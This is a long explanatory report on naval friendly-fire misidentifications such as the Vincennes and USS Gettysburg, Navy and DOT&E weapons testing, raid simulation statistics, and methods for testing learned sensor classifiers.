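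The captain of the Sides had much the same information and judged the aircraft to be no threat. He considered its course relative to his ship, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his sailors identified it as an airliner and said they told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. According to Cox, the captain reached the same conclusion but did not share it because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, understood the situation better. The captain's judgment shows that the available data could support the right answer. He could judge more calmly because he was not under attack, so this does not prove that Rogers had an easy decision.

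Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Fogarty also recommended design changes so that the large screens could show altitude and the IFF unit's listening distance would follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. UTC on 21 December 2024 (22 December in the Red Sea), the Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second missed the other jet, passing one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

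The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with many of the conclusions blacked out. Marine Corps Times reports that the ship's information had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16 had "noticeably degraded", and on the night itself it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The IFF equipment had repeated faults that the strike group (the carrier and its escorts) had largely left unaddressed.

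Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) summarises other accounts of the investigation. The faults included outdated IFF returns on the screen and missing displays for Mode 5, the encrypted mode that American military aircraft use to prove they are friendly. By one account, the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. The sailors on watch were unclear about which functions were working.

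The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that, shortly before the shots, the Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead had its own malfunction. The watch in the combat information center was also changing. According to The Washington Times (2025), the sailors who took over did not know about the IFF malfunction.

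The returning fighters appeared on the ship's displays as "unknown". The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the strike group had been defending itself against missiles and drones for hours. They concluded the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly, along with distractions on watch. As in the earlier probability example, if the crew had known the condition of the IFF equipment, they would have had much less reason to treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

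They also knew little about the other ships' plans. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that night's air strikes. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. When commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to air defence that night, the Gettysburg's captain was surprised enough to call his superiors.

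### Almost five minutes without a cease-fire

At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a contact that others were treating as a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." At least one display in the group evidently showed the correct identity while the Gettysburg was firing.

The strike group's battle watch captain could have overruled the cruiser, but he gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Under command by negation, the Gettysburg could continue unless he intervened. An order at that point was too late for either jet, since he would have had to act within about a minute to prevent the second launch. The investigation found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second launch, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming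 missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

The investigation also found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and concluded that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it. It judged him more harshly than Rogers had been judged, although the Gettysburg's equipment was in worse condition.

### The cooperative engagement network

Aegis ships can also share radar measurements directly through a network called Cooperative Engagement Capability. If it had been working, it might have supplied the jets' identities even though Link 16 and the ship's own IFF were having problems.

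Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, says in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the network was down that night and that the ship had not reported the fault. He wrote this months before the Navy released its investigation. He also says that the Navy had delivered software to the Gettysburg without disclosing known defects, which sometimes delayed Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and identifications from radar emissions.

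If his account is right, the ship correctly identified the jet twice and lost the identification both times. He says one operator received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. When the radar picked the jet up again, somebody labelled it a missile. He says another operator recognised the jet's radar and reported it by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the software.

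Eyer relies on unnamed sources, so his account needs confirmation. The investigation supports parts of it. Defense-Aerospace lists a failure to match IFF data with the cooperative network among the faults, and Ubirata Online reports that, early in the deployment, there was "significant degradation" in the ship's main system for working with others. Neither shows whether the network was running when the Gettysburg fired. This matters because the crew would be more likely to notice a network that was switched off than one that was on but receiving no usable IFF data.

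### Did crews fail sound equipment?

After the Vincennes report leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* summed up one explanation. That explanation fits the Stark fairly well, at least according to Sharp's findings, because the crew had a correct warning and a system that could have responded, but did not use the system properly.

Operator error only partly explains the Vincennes misidentification. Nobody has found a fault in the altitude data, and a glance at the right readout would have corrected the crew's reports. The officer coordinating air defence also struggled with his console, repeatedly pressing "engage" when the system was prompting him to select a weapon. Another sailor requested a guidance radar more than 20 times before the system assigned one. But the Mode II code did appear on a display that worked as designed, and the design allowed a reply from the airport to look like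 one from the aircraft. Training operators to move the setting could have reduced the risk of that error, and a design that moved the setting automatically would have eliminated the error.

Blaming the Gettysburg shootdown on the crew alone is hard to defend. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes it to limited joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up firmly when something looks wrong), and does not mention the equipment. Yet the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and one official said that the IFF problem seemed to extend "across the board", beyond the cruiser. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed is hard to reconcile with the malfunctions reported in the same article.

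### Or did the equipment hide its faults?

The equipment on the Vincennes was mostly in good condition, so hidden faults are an unlikely explanation for the misidentification. Technicians later found that one of 16 components in an IFF antenna had no output, but the investigation did not consider this significant. The problem was that misleading information was displayed more prominently than the accurate information, which was inconveniently placed.

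The explanation is stronger for the Gettysburg, where an outdated IFF return could look like a current one. But when a system breaks down every couple of hours, its users can see that it is unreliable. Someone on the ship must have known about many of the faults, but that knowledge did not reach the people deciding whether to fire.

The reported faults went unnoticed by people who needed to know about them, for different reasons. If Eyer is right, the Navy's engineers knew about software defects and did not tell the crew, and the crew knew the ship's cooperative network was down and did not tell the strike group. The Washington Times describes an IFF malfunction that the new watch did not know about. Only the software defects were impossible for the crew to discover in time. Better software would not have fixed a poor handover between watches, but a display that clearly marked IFF as faulty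 might have, because the warning would have stayed on the screen when the watch changed.

The evidence from the Gettysburg therefore partly supports both explanations. Faulty equipment made the jets look unfamiliar, and poor coordination kept people who had identified them correctly from stopping the shots. The Navy has responded to both problems with software repairs and 15 training initiatives.

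### How often the systems are right

These cases became public because they ended badly. They show how identification can fail but not how often it does, since the public record has no count of the contacts that crews identified correctly with the same equipment.

The Vincennes investigation gives some indication of the missing total. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, although one regional control center handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week. Crews evidently left nearly all airliners alone. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they identified the airliners correctly, because many of those flights were high or far away and easy to ignore, and a crew can leave an airliner alone without identifying it.

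Less serious mistakes are easier to miss. On 8 June 1988, the frigate Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. A British Airways flight turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. Dubai's controllers protested and the American embassy apologised, but the incident appears only as background in the investigation of a much worse one.

The error rate in the Red Sea is just as uncertain. Houthi forces had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg shootdown, but that is not the number of targets the ships fired at. The two friendly jets would make up about 1% of all targets if the ships had fired at 200 real threats, and about 4% if they had fired at 50. Neither percentage would include attackers that crews failed to recognise or friendly aircraft that they nearly shot at.

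The three cases also cannot show whether crews would have done better without the software. Only a trial comparing crews with and without it could determine that. A crew plotting contacts by hand would not have put a reply from the airport beside the wrong track on an electronic display, but it might have lost track of the airliner altogether.

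## Testing whole ships with live firings and simulation

To find out how often a ship's defences work, testers send missile-like targets at real ships and run computer simulations of attacks. They need both because live firings are too few to measure a success rate, and there is no good reason to trust a simulation until its results have matched some live firings.

### Who tests a ship, and when

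Testing a new class of ship can take more than a decade. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), an audit from the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for the US Congress, describes three main kinds of test:

| Test | Who runs it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental | Contractors, university laboratories, Navy warfare centres | Find design faults before production or deployment |
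| Live fire | Government testers | Measure how well the ship survives weapons, and what its own weapons do to a target |
| Operational | The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, with fleet sailors as crew | Find out whether an ordinary crew can do the job in realistic conditions |

Live fire testing mainly assesses damage, and it includes shock trials, in which the Navy sets off an explosive charge underwater near the ship. Firing a target missile at a ship to test its defences usually counts as operational testing. The Navy tries to combine developmental and operational testing in the same event, since faults cost less to fix if engineers find them early.

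A system can pass every developmental test and still fail an operational one. In DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report* (2014), Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's test director, cited the P-8A, a Navy aircraft that hunts submarines. Its key requirements covered areas such as reliability, radios, and how far it could carry its weapons and sonobuoys. Gilmore noted that an aircraft could meet all of them and still be unable to find and sink a submarine. Similarly, if the specification for a decision aid requires only that it rank 100 tracks within a second, software that ranks them badly can pass.

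### Why independent approval matters

The manager of a shipbuilding programme has to deliver the ship on time and within budget, and also pays for most of the testing. The manager therefore has a reason to prefer a short test under easy conditions.

Two organisations outside the programme limit this. The Operational Test and Evaluation Force runs the test, but it is part of the Navy. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, is outside the Navy and must approve the operational test plan before testing starts. Afterwards it judges whether the test was adequate and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam.

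DOT&E withheld full approval of a revised test plan for the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford because the Navy had not explained well enough how it would collect data on breakdowns. The Navy submitted an improved plan in February 2025, and DOT&E then approved it.

The office cannot stop a ship from deploying before its testing is finished, though. The Ford began its initial operational test in 2022 and deployed in May 2023, and the test is due to continue into fiscal 2027. The Zumwalt class of destroyers began its test in October 2021. That test will also continue into fiscal 2027, partly because one of the ships deployed in March 2025 before finishing its test events. By 2022, both types of littoral combat ship had deployed without any operational test of their defences against anti-ship missiles. GAO points out that crews on such ships may first learn the limits of their equipment during exercises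 or deployments.

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), Hegseth's memo blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. The office has since regained some posts, as figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show:

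| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |

In a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), two members of Congress cite GAO for a starting figure of 126 authorised posts, so the two counts evidently use different definitions.

DOT&E also cut the number of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, each civilian post now covers about 3.8 programmes on average, up from about 3. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that crews were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. GAO did find that the reorganisation streamlined some processes.

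The office has had a Senate-confirmed director, Amy Henninger, since March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The two members of Congress argue that it is not doing so.

The public also has less access to the results. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to the watchdog group POGO, which found the files still reachable in mid-August and republished them. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that by the end of August readers needed a Defense Department access card to view the reports. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them.

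That fear is reasonable, since a language model can compare 25 years of reports in minutes. But the reports were already unclassified, with sensitive findings kept in classified versions, and an adversary can still read POGO's copies. Any future reports that can only be read with an access card will be a greater loss, because these reports are the main public record of which ships the Navy has and hasn't tested.

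### Why there are so few live shots

The most realistic test of a ship's defences is to send several targets at it at once and let the crew respond. Safety rules forbid this at close range with people aboard. Even a successful interception leaves debris moving toward the ship at high speed, and DOT&E, quoted in Defense Daily, judged that targets and debris "pose an unacceptable risk to personnel". For close-in tests the Navy uses an old, uncrewed destroyer steered by remote control.

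Suitable targets are scarce too. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that the Navy's supersonic target needs to fly more evasive paths and steeper dives to represent some real missiles. The Navy also lacks a target that switches from subsonic to supersonic flight, as some missiles do. A ship that performs well against the available targets may do worse against a missile that behaves differently.

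Interceptors can also run short. The fiscal 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise* warned that the Navy might not have enough spare Evolved Sea Sparrow missiles of an older, out-of-production type to test two new ships.

Planned firings are often delayed. Around 2016 the Navy postponed tests of Aegis against fast, low-flying targets because of target shortages, scheduling and weather, according to Defense Daily. In early 2025 unplanned maintenance prevented a series of firings on the Ford. Testers have to work around a ship's deployments and repairs, and the fleet's needs usually take priority.

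### What ten successes prove

Suppose a ship faces ten targets, one at a time, and stops them all. At the usual 95% confidence level, testers can conclude only that its true success rate is at least about 74%. A ship with a 74% success rate would still stop all ten about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

| Result | Success rate is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 successes in 3 trials | 37% |
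| 9 successes in 10 trials | 61% |
| 10 successes in 10 trials | 74% |
| 30 successes in 30 trials | 90% |
| 59 successes in 59 trials | 95% |

To show that a ship fails less than 5% of the time, testers need 59 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need 93 in total.

These figures also assume that every trial uses the same conditions and software. If five of the ten targets fly low over the water and five dive from above, the testers have only five trials of each kind. If engineers fix the software after the sixth firing, the first six firings tested a version that no ship will use.

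Testers can learn more from each shot by recording measurements as well as successes. Suppose a ship must detect a missile at least 15 kilometres away to have time to stop it, and it detects five targets at 20, 21, 21, 22 and 23 kilometres. Counted only as five passes, these results show that the ship detects at least 55% of missiles in time. But the distances are close together and far above 15 kilometres, so if they follow a bell curve, they support a rate of at least 98%. Gilmore estimated that such measurements cut the size of a test by at least half. The saving depends on the bell-curve assumption, however, and five shots can't rule out an occasional very late detection with a different cause.

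Testers can also plan the conditions so that each shot can be used in several comparisons. With eight firings, they can try every combination of a low or diving target, a calm or rough sea, and one target or two. To measure the effect of diving, they compare the four firings with diving targets against the other four. They then regroup the same eight firings to measure the effects of sea state and number of targets. This method, called design of experiments, is still DOT&E policy. It works well for finding large effects, but eight shots are still too few to measure a success rate.

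### Modelling a raid

The Navy sets requirements for a ship's probability of raid annihilation, the chance that the ship defeats every missile in an incoming group. The Navy has used the same general method for carriers and amphibious ships since 2005.

Engineers start by connecting separate models of the ship's equipment. For a carrier, these include its radars, electronic warfare equipment, track-sharing network, Ship Self-Defense System, interceptor missiles and guns. In each run, the radar model determines when the ship would detect each incoming missile. The model of the combat management system forms tracks and assigns weapons, and the interceptor model determines whether each shot succeeds. Several steps include random variation, as real engagements do, so two runs of the same raid can end differently.

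The Navy then carries out live firings in two phases. The first is against the remotely controlled test ship, which has the same combat system, and the second is against the lead ship of the class with its crew aboard. Engineers run the model under the conditions of each firing and compare its results with those of the firing.

Counting hits and misses is a weak check on a model. Suppose the model predicts a 90% success rate and the ship stops four targets out of five. That result would occur 33% of the time if the true rate were 90%, and 26% of the time if it were 60%, so it hardly distinguishes a good model from a bad one. Engineers learn more by comparing the model's predictions with the live firing at each step, such as the range at which the radar first detected the target, the moment of launch and how close the interceptor came.

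If the match is good enough, accreditation comes next. A Pentagon instruction of December 2024 forbids accreditation for operational testing until verification and validation are complete. It also requires statistical estimates of how uncertain the model's results are.

Finally, testers run the accredited model on many more raids than they could stage, varying the type and number of missiles and other conditions. If the ship defeats every missile in 870 of 1,000 runs, its estimated chance of defeating a whole raid is 87%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points due to chance variation between runs. This margin does not account for errors in the model itself. If the model assumes that the radar detects missiles earlier than it really does, even a million runs will not correct the estimate, although they will reduce the margin of error.

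The model of the attacking missile can also be wrong. DOT&E reports that recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. A simulation can include dozens of other missiles, but its predictions for them are less well supported.

### Four missiles at once

If a ship has a 90% chance of stopping each missile, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of stopping all four in a group of four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To have a 90% chance of stopping all four, it would need a 97.4% chance against each. Showing a rate that high by live firing alone would take about 114 single-missile trials without a failure, so the Navy depends on simulation.

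The outcomes are seldom fully independent, because the same radar, software and crew handle every missile. The single-missile success rate is therefore not enough to predict how a raid will turn out. Suppose all of the ship's failures have one cause, such as a radar fault, that affects either the whole raid or none of it. The ship still stops 90% of missiles on average, but it stops all four in 90% of raids, compared with 66% if the outcomes were independent, and stops none in the other 10%.

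A fault that appears only when several missiles arrive together has the opposite effect, and single-missile tests would not reveal it. If the ship's network drops one missile's track in one raid out of five, and the crew cannot engage a missile without a track, the chance of stopping all four falls from 66% to 52%.

Something like this happened in testing for the Ford, when the carrier's radar and its Cooperative Engagement Capability network failed to keep track of one target in a raid of several, according to Task & Purpose. The Pentagon acknowledged that the raid was harder than planned, and a Navy spokesman said the ship's defences were performing as expected. By then, the Navy had completed only one of four planned tests of the Ford's defences on the test ship, according to Business Insider's *Testing suggests the US Navy's $13 billion supercarrier isn't ready to defend*.

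A raid model can include only the shared faults its engineers know about. If they calculate the probability of stopping each missile separately and multiply the results, they are assuming the outcomes are independent without testing it. Live firings with several targets are the best check on that assumption, but they are also the hardest to arrange.

### The Zumwalt runs of May 2025

The Zumwalt class is the most recent public example of combining live firings with simulation. In fiscal 2021 the Navy held three missile events on the test ship, partly to validate the simulation. Inside Defense reported that the events revealed performance limitations. Even three successes would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate was at least 37%.

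In December 2024 the Zumwalt programme office finished reviewing the joined models and recommended that the Operational Test and Evaluation Force accredit them. The force completed the raid annihilation runs in May 2025. These runs covered missile and aircraft attacks in many more scenarios than the live firings had.

DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, the public account of the runs, does not give their results or confirm that the models were accredited. DOT&E was still working with the Navy's testers to ensure they used the simulation appropriately, and it judged the data insufficient to determine whether the ships are effective. The runs show that the Navy can carry the method through to its last step, but they do not yet provide public evidence that a Zumwalt can defeat a raid.

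The Navy's final report on the same ships' vulnerability to weapons, completed in fiscal 2025, relied on another set of models, which the Navy had not verified, validated or accredited. Engineers had not updated these models to match the ships as built, and the Navy cited shortages of money and time as the reason. DOT&E concluded that nobody can confirm that the report's findings are accurate.

### When simulations and firings disagree

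In his introduction to the 2013 report, Gilmore wrote that the Navy's simulations were useful but had "not been able to reproduce the results of many of these tests" on the remotely controlled ship. He added that the firings had exposed critical problems in the defences of carriers and amphibious ships that the Navy would otherwise have missed.

The Navy later corrected many of those problems, but it did so by repairing the ships' combat systems, not the models that had failed to predict the test results. GAO reports that the Navy now uses data from live firings to validate simulations for its destroyers, carriers and amphibious ships, so the models have probably improved since 2013. There appears to be no public comparison of their current predictions with the results of live firings.

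The Ford shows how long such a comparison can take. In fiscal 2022 the Navy planned to conduct the live firings and the raid simulation in fiscal 2024. DOT&E's next-to-last report gave fiscal 2025 as the new date for the self-defence tests. Maintenance prevented the firings that year, and the Navy had not set another date when DOT&E last reported. Without the firings, the Navy cannot validate the Ford's raid model. Fixes for faults that DOT&E described in a classified report in April 2022 remain largely unfunded.

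Simulations can also miss physical effects. In 2021 the Navy set off explosions near the Ford and found design problems that modelling and component tests had missed, according to Shephard Media's *Ford-class carriers still struggle to hit design targets, says DOT&E*. This shock trial also suggests that separately tested parts can have problems when combined, though it did not test decision software.

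Navy test officials told GAO that one of their simulations is accurate enough to have cut live tests by at least half, saving millions of dollars. The public version of the audit does not identify the simulation. Building it took decades of steady funding and a large amount of live data, which is a reason to continue live firings for some years before reducing them.

### The self-defense test ship

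The Navy's remotely controlled ship is the former USS Paul F. Foster, a destroyer that has filled this role since 2006. It has served for nearly 50 years in total and is the last ship of its class still operating.

GAO's auditors visited the ship during repairs in November 2024 and found the steel and aluminium of its hull degraded throughout. In places the metal could not be welded, so workers had covered it with composite patches. Several tanks had holes in their tops, and workers made a new hole while cleaning a tank with low-pressure water. The remote steering system had recurring communication errors, and the Navy plans to upgrade it. Repairs ended in May 2025, but the ship has not been in a dry dock since 2012 and the Navy has no plans to put it in one.

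The Navy expects to retire the test ship in fiscal 2029 and has not settled on a replacement, despite several studies between 2013 and 2023. The Navy had identified five older Arleigh Burke destroyers as candidates, but in October 2024 the Secretary of the Navy extended their service in the fleet, which left none immediately available.

Navy acquisition officials told GAO that they had no requirement for a test ship after fiscal 2029. The Operational Test and Evaluation Force and DOT&E disagreed, arguing that crewed ships still cannot safely take part in these firings, that simulations still need live data, and that delays will probably push some of the current tests past 2029. The testers have the stronger case. According to GAO, the requirement is missing largely because newer programmes have not yet reached the stage of writing one, so they may still need the ship.

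### GAO's recommendations and the Navy's replies

GAO made three recommendations in January 2026. The first was to give fleet organisations, which crew the ships and write their tactics, a consistent place on the teams that plan each test. Some fleet officials had told the auditors that they were barely involved and could not make sure that tests reflected the latest threats. The Navy rejected this recommendation, saying that other Navy offices already represent the fleet. But it promised to recommend in its next test manual that programmes invite fleet representatives. The Navy thus accepted much of GAO's argument but left the decision to each programme.

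The Navy agreed with a second recommendation, to plan its spending on digital test tools for the fleet as a whole. Each programme currently pays for its own models and has little reason to maintain them for anyone else. Navy officials described losing data, collecting the same data twice and shipping hard drives between sites. Engineers need records from many firings to validate a raid model, so losing data makes validation harder.

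GAO also asked the Navy to decide how it will keep the ability to test self-defence systems, in time to include the cost in future budgets. The Navy partly agreed, accepting that it needs a follow-on test ship, but GAO still found no definite plan.

The delay matters for testing the software described earlier. In 2016 the Secretary of Defense told the Navy to start paying for parts of an Aegis-equipped test ship, and DOT&E warned that without such a ship, testers could not gather all the live data they needed to accredit the raid model for the newest destroyers. DOT&E now wants a successor to the Foster to test both Aegis and the Integrated Combat System. If the Foster retires before it is replaced, the Navy will have nowhere to check the Integrated Combat System's close-in performance against live targets, even though the developer plans to update the software every six months.

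## Testing components that learn from data

A live firing or a simulated raid tests the whole ship. A component that learned its behaviour from data, such as a sonar classifier or a vessel-detecting camera, also needs its own tests, because passing a fixed test is weaker evidence of reliability for such a component than for one that follows written rules.

### Why one passed test proves less

Suppose a doctrine statement alerts the crew to any track that is faster than 300 knots and gives no IFF reply. A tester can read the rule, try it at 299 and 301 knots, and be fairly sure how it will handle every other speed. A learned component that is right at 250 and 350 knots may still be wrong at 300, because nobody specified how its answer should depend on speed.

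Testers cannot close these gaps by testing every combination of inputs. A component with ten inputs, each with five levels, has almost ten million combinations. The doctrine statement uses only two inputs, so 25 combinations cover it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can change their output. The guidebook treats rule-based AI as "just software", for which ordinary test methods still work.

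Conditions also change after the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026), a paper on recognising types of underwater signal, distinguishes four kinds: a new noise level, new waters, signal settings absent from the training data, and the move from simulation to the sea. A warship could easily encounter all four on one deployment.

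Each retraining produces a new component. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI, notes that training twice on the same data can produce different models. Test results from before a retraining therefore apply to the earlier version, which the ship may no longer carry.

### Choosing conditions and holding back data

A test programme starts with a list of the conditions in which the component is supposed to work. For a ship's camera, the list might cover vessels longer than 10 metres, within five kilometres, by day or night, in waves up to four metres high. The British Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) uses the term "operational design domain" for these conditions.

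Testers use the list to work out what data they need. Four seasons, three sea states, day and night, and coast and open sea make 48 combinations. A collection of 10,000 images averages about 208 per combination, but if most show calm summer days, there may be none of a rough winter night near a coast. The European Defence Agency warns that developers typically train and test models on only a few curated data sets.

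Testers hold back data in whole blocks. They might train a network on recordings from every port except one and test it on the remaining port, then do the same for seasons and sensor types. When Hashemi and colleagues held back whole ships, their best network's accuracy fell sharply. But all their recordings came from two hydrophones in one Canadian strait, so even the lower figure does not show how the network would do elsewhere. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) divides the DeepShip collection by time, training on older recordings and testing on newer ones. This is closer to a navy's situation, since a navy always trains on past recordings and uses the network on new ones.

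A single split of the data into training and test sets is not enough to measure accuracy reliably, because the result can depend on which ships are held back. Hashemi and colleagues held back different ships from the DeepShip dataset in each of five runs, and accuracy averaged 59%, with a spread of about eight percentage points. The spread was only about three points when the same ships could appear in both training and test data, which made that misleading test look more precise than the fair one.

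### A sonar classifier in new waters

Hu and colleagues trained a network on ships recorded near Vancouver and tested it on ships recorded near Vigo in Spain, so both the waters and the equipment changed. Its accuracy on familiar ship types was 47%, compared with 69% in the test described earlier, which simulated changes of noise and equipment but kept to the original waters. Part of the drop arose because the network had to choose among four ship types in the Vigo test and three in the earlier one, so guessing would have scored 25% rather than 33%.

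Three methods that retune the network automatically did even worse on the Vigo recordings, at about 29%. The paper's own method, which combines four kinds of spectrogram with three ready-made audio models, reached 75%, so better design can make up for much of the loss. The 75% figure could easily be several points off. The 2,035 clips in the Vigo test came from only 85 recordings, some of them of unfamiliar vessels or background noise. Clips from the same recording are much alike, so they count as far fewer than 2,035 independent tests.

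Shift affects other learned components too, as it did the CAGE cyber defenders when the simulated attacker's priorities changed.

### Counting errors by condition

An overall score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a camera detects 380 of 400 vessels in a test, or 95%. It finds 372 of the 380 merchant ships but only 8 of the 20 small boats, or 40%. If small boats are the most likely attackers, the 40% matters most. With only 20 boats in the test, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Testers therefore need enough examples of each important condition, as well as a large total.

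Hashemi and colleagues found that a ship's own characteristics predicted whether their network would be right far better than the ship's distance from the hydrophone did. Sorting the network's errors only by distance would therefore miss most of the pattern in them.

CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, a camera that detects more small boats does not help the crew if its alerts reach the watch officer too late.

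### Checking calibration

Many learned components display a confidence figure beside each label. The component is well calibrated if its labels are right as often as those figures suggest, so that about 80 of every 100 labels marked "80%" are correct. To check this, testers group the results by stated confidence and count the correct labels in each group. In this invented example, a classifier has labelled 1,000 contacts:

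| Stated confidence | Contacts | Correct labels | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 300 | 222 | 74% | 6 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of contacts, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 10, or 7.2 percentage points. The largest gap, 10 points, is in the group that officers are most likely to act on. If 95% of that group's 500 labels were correct, 25 would be wrong, but 75 are wrong.

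Engineers can correct the display to show 85% instead of 95%. The labels stay the same, but officers get a more accurate idea of how far to trust them. The corrected figure may still be wrong in particular places. Suppose 400 of the 500 contacts were in open sea, where 376 labels were correct, and the other 100 were near a coast, where only 49 were correct. Then 85% is too low for the open sea (94%) and far too high for the coast (49%). The software needs a separate correction for each, or at least a warning when the ship enters waters where the correction does not hold.

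A component can be well calibrated without being useful. If 10% of contacts are hostile, software that gives every contact a 10% chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish an attacker from a fishing boat.

### Degraded and manipulated inputs

Sensors at sea get wet, drift out of adjustment and break. Testers can simulate these problems by taking recordings with known answers and degrading them in steps until accuracy falls sharply. Hu and colleagues processed their test recordings to simulate seven conditions, including a different sensor response, added noise and an echo delayed by four milliseconds.

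How a component fails matters as well as when it fails. A camera system that outputs "unknown" in fog is safer than one that keeps labelling vessels with 95% confidence. Testers should also check whether a component outputs "unknown" for objects missing from its training data, such as unfamiliar radars.

An opponent may also manipulate the inputs. Random noise is a poor test of this, because a component that tolerates nearly all random changes may still fail on the one that an opponent has searched for. Specialists therefore have to attack the component themselves. If their attacks fail, this shows only that the component withstood the methods they tried.

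Corrupted training data are harder to detect, since the component may behave normally until it receives one particular kind of input. It helps to record where each item came from and who has handled it since. Hashemi and colleagues, for example, labelled ship sounds using AIS broadcasts, as is usual in such work, so a crew that broadcast a false ship type would put a wrong label into the training data.

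### Retesting after every update

An update can improve a component's overall score and still make it worse at something the crew depends on. Suppose the old version of a classifier correctly identifies 900 of 1,000 stored contacts and the new version 920. The new version may have corrected 60 old errors and introduced 40 new ones. If all 40 involve the same type of patrol boat, the crew's experience with the old version will mislead them about that type.

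Testers can find such changes by running both versions on the same examples and looking at every label that differs. A computer that handles 100 clips a second can process 10,000 in under two minutes, so the check is feasible even for SensorMAX, the helicopter sonar aid that operators retrain in under five minutes. Testers should repeat the check when engineers shrink a model to fit a ship's computers, or when the ship gets a new sensor.

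A fixed set of test examples becomes less informative the more often developers use it. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a component that are each correct 80% of the time, tests them on the same 400 examples and keeps the best. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 84% by luck. Testers need to keep some examples hidden from developers and add new ones regularly.

In a January 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set a goal of deploying the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. Automated tests can be finished in that time, but trials with crews at sea usually take longer. It is therefore hard to meet the deadline and also properly retest tools that affect decisions to fire.

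### Monitoring in service

Crews seldom learn the right answer straight away, so monitoring software often has to look for changes in the inputs instead. Hu and colleagues' method scores each sound clip by how unfamiliar it is, then compares the 25th percentile of the latest 600 scores with the 25th percentile from before deployment. A few strange ships barely change this figure. If it rises, even the most familiar clips sound less familiar than before, so the waters or the equipment have probably changed.

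With five-second clips, 600 scores cover 50 minutes of sound, which is short enough for a sonar watch but far too long for a missile attack. The method can also miss a change in what a signal means. If a fishing fleet buys radars that only warships used to carry, the old label is wrong even though the signals are the same.

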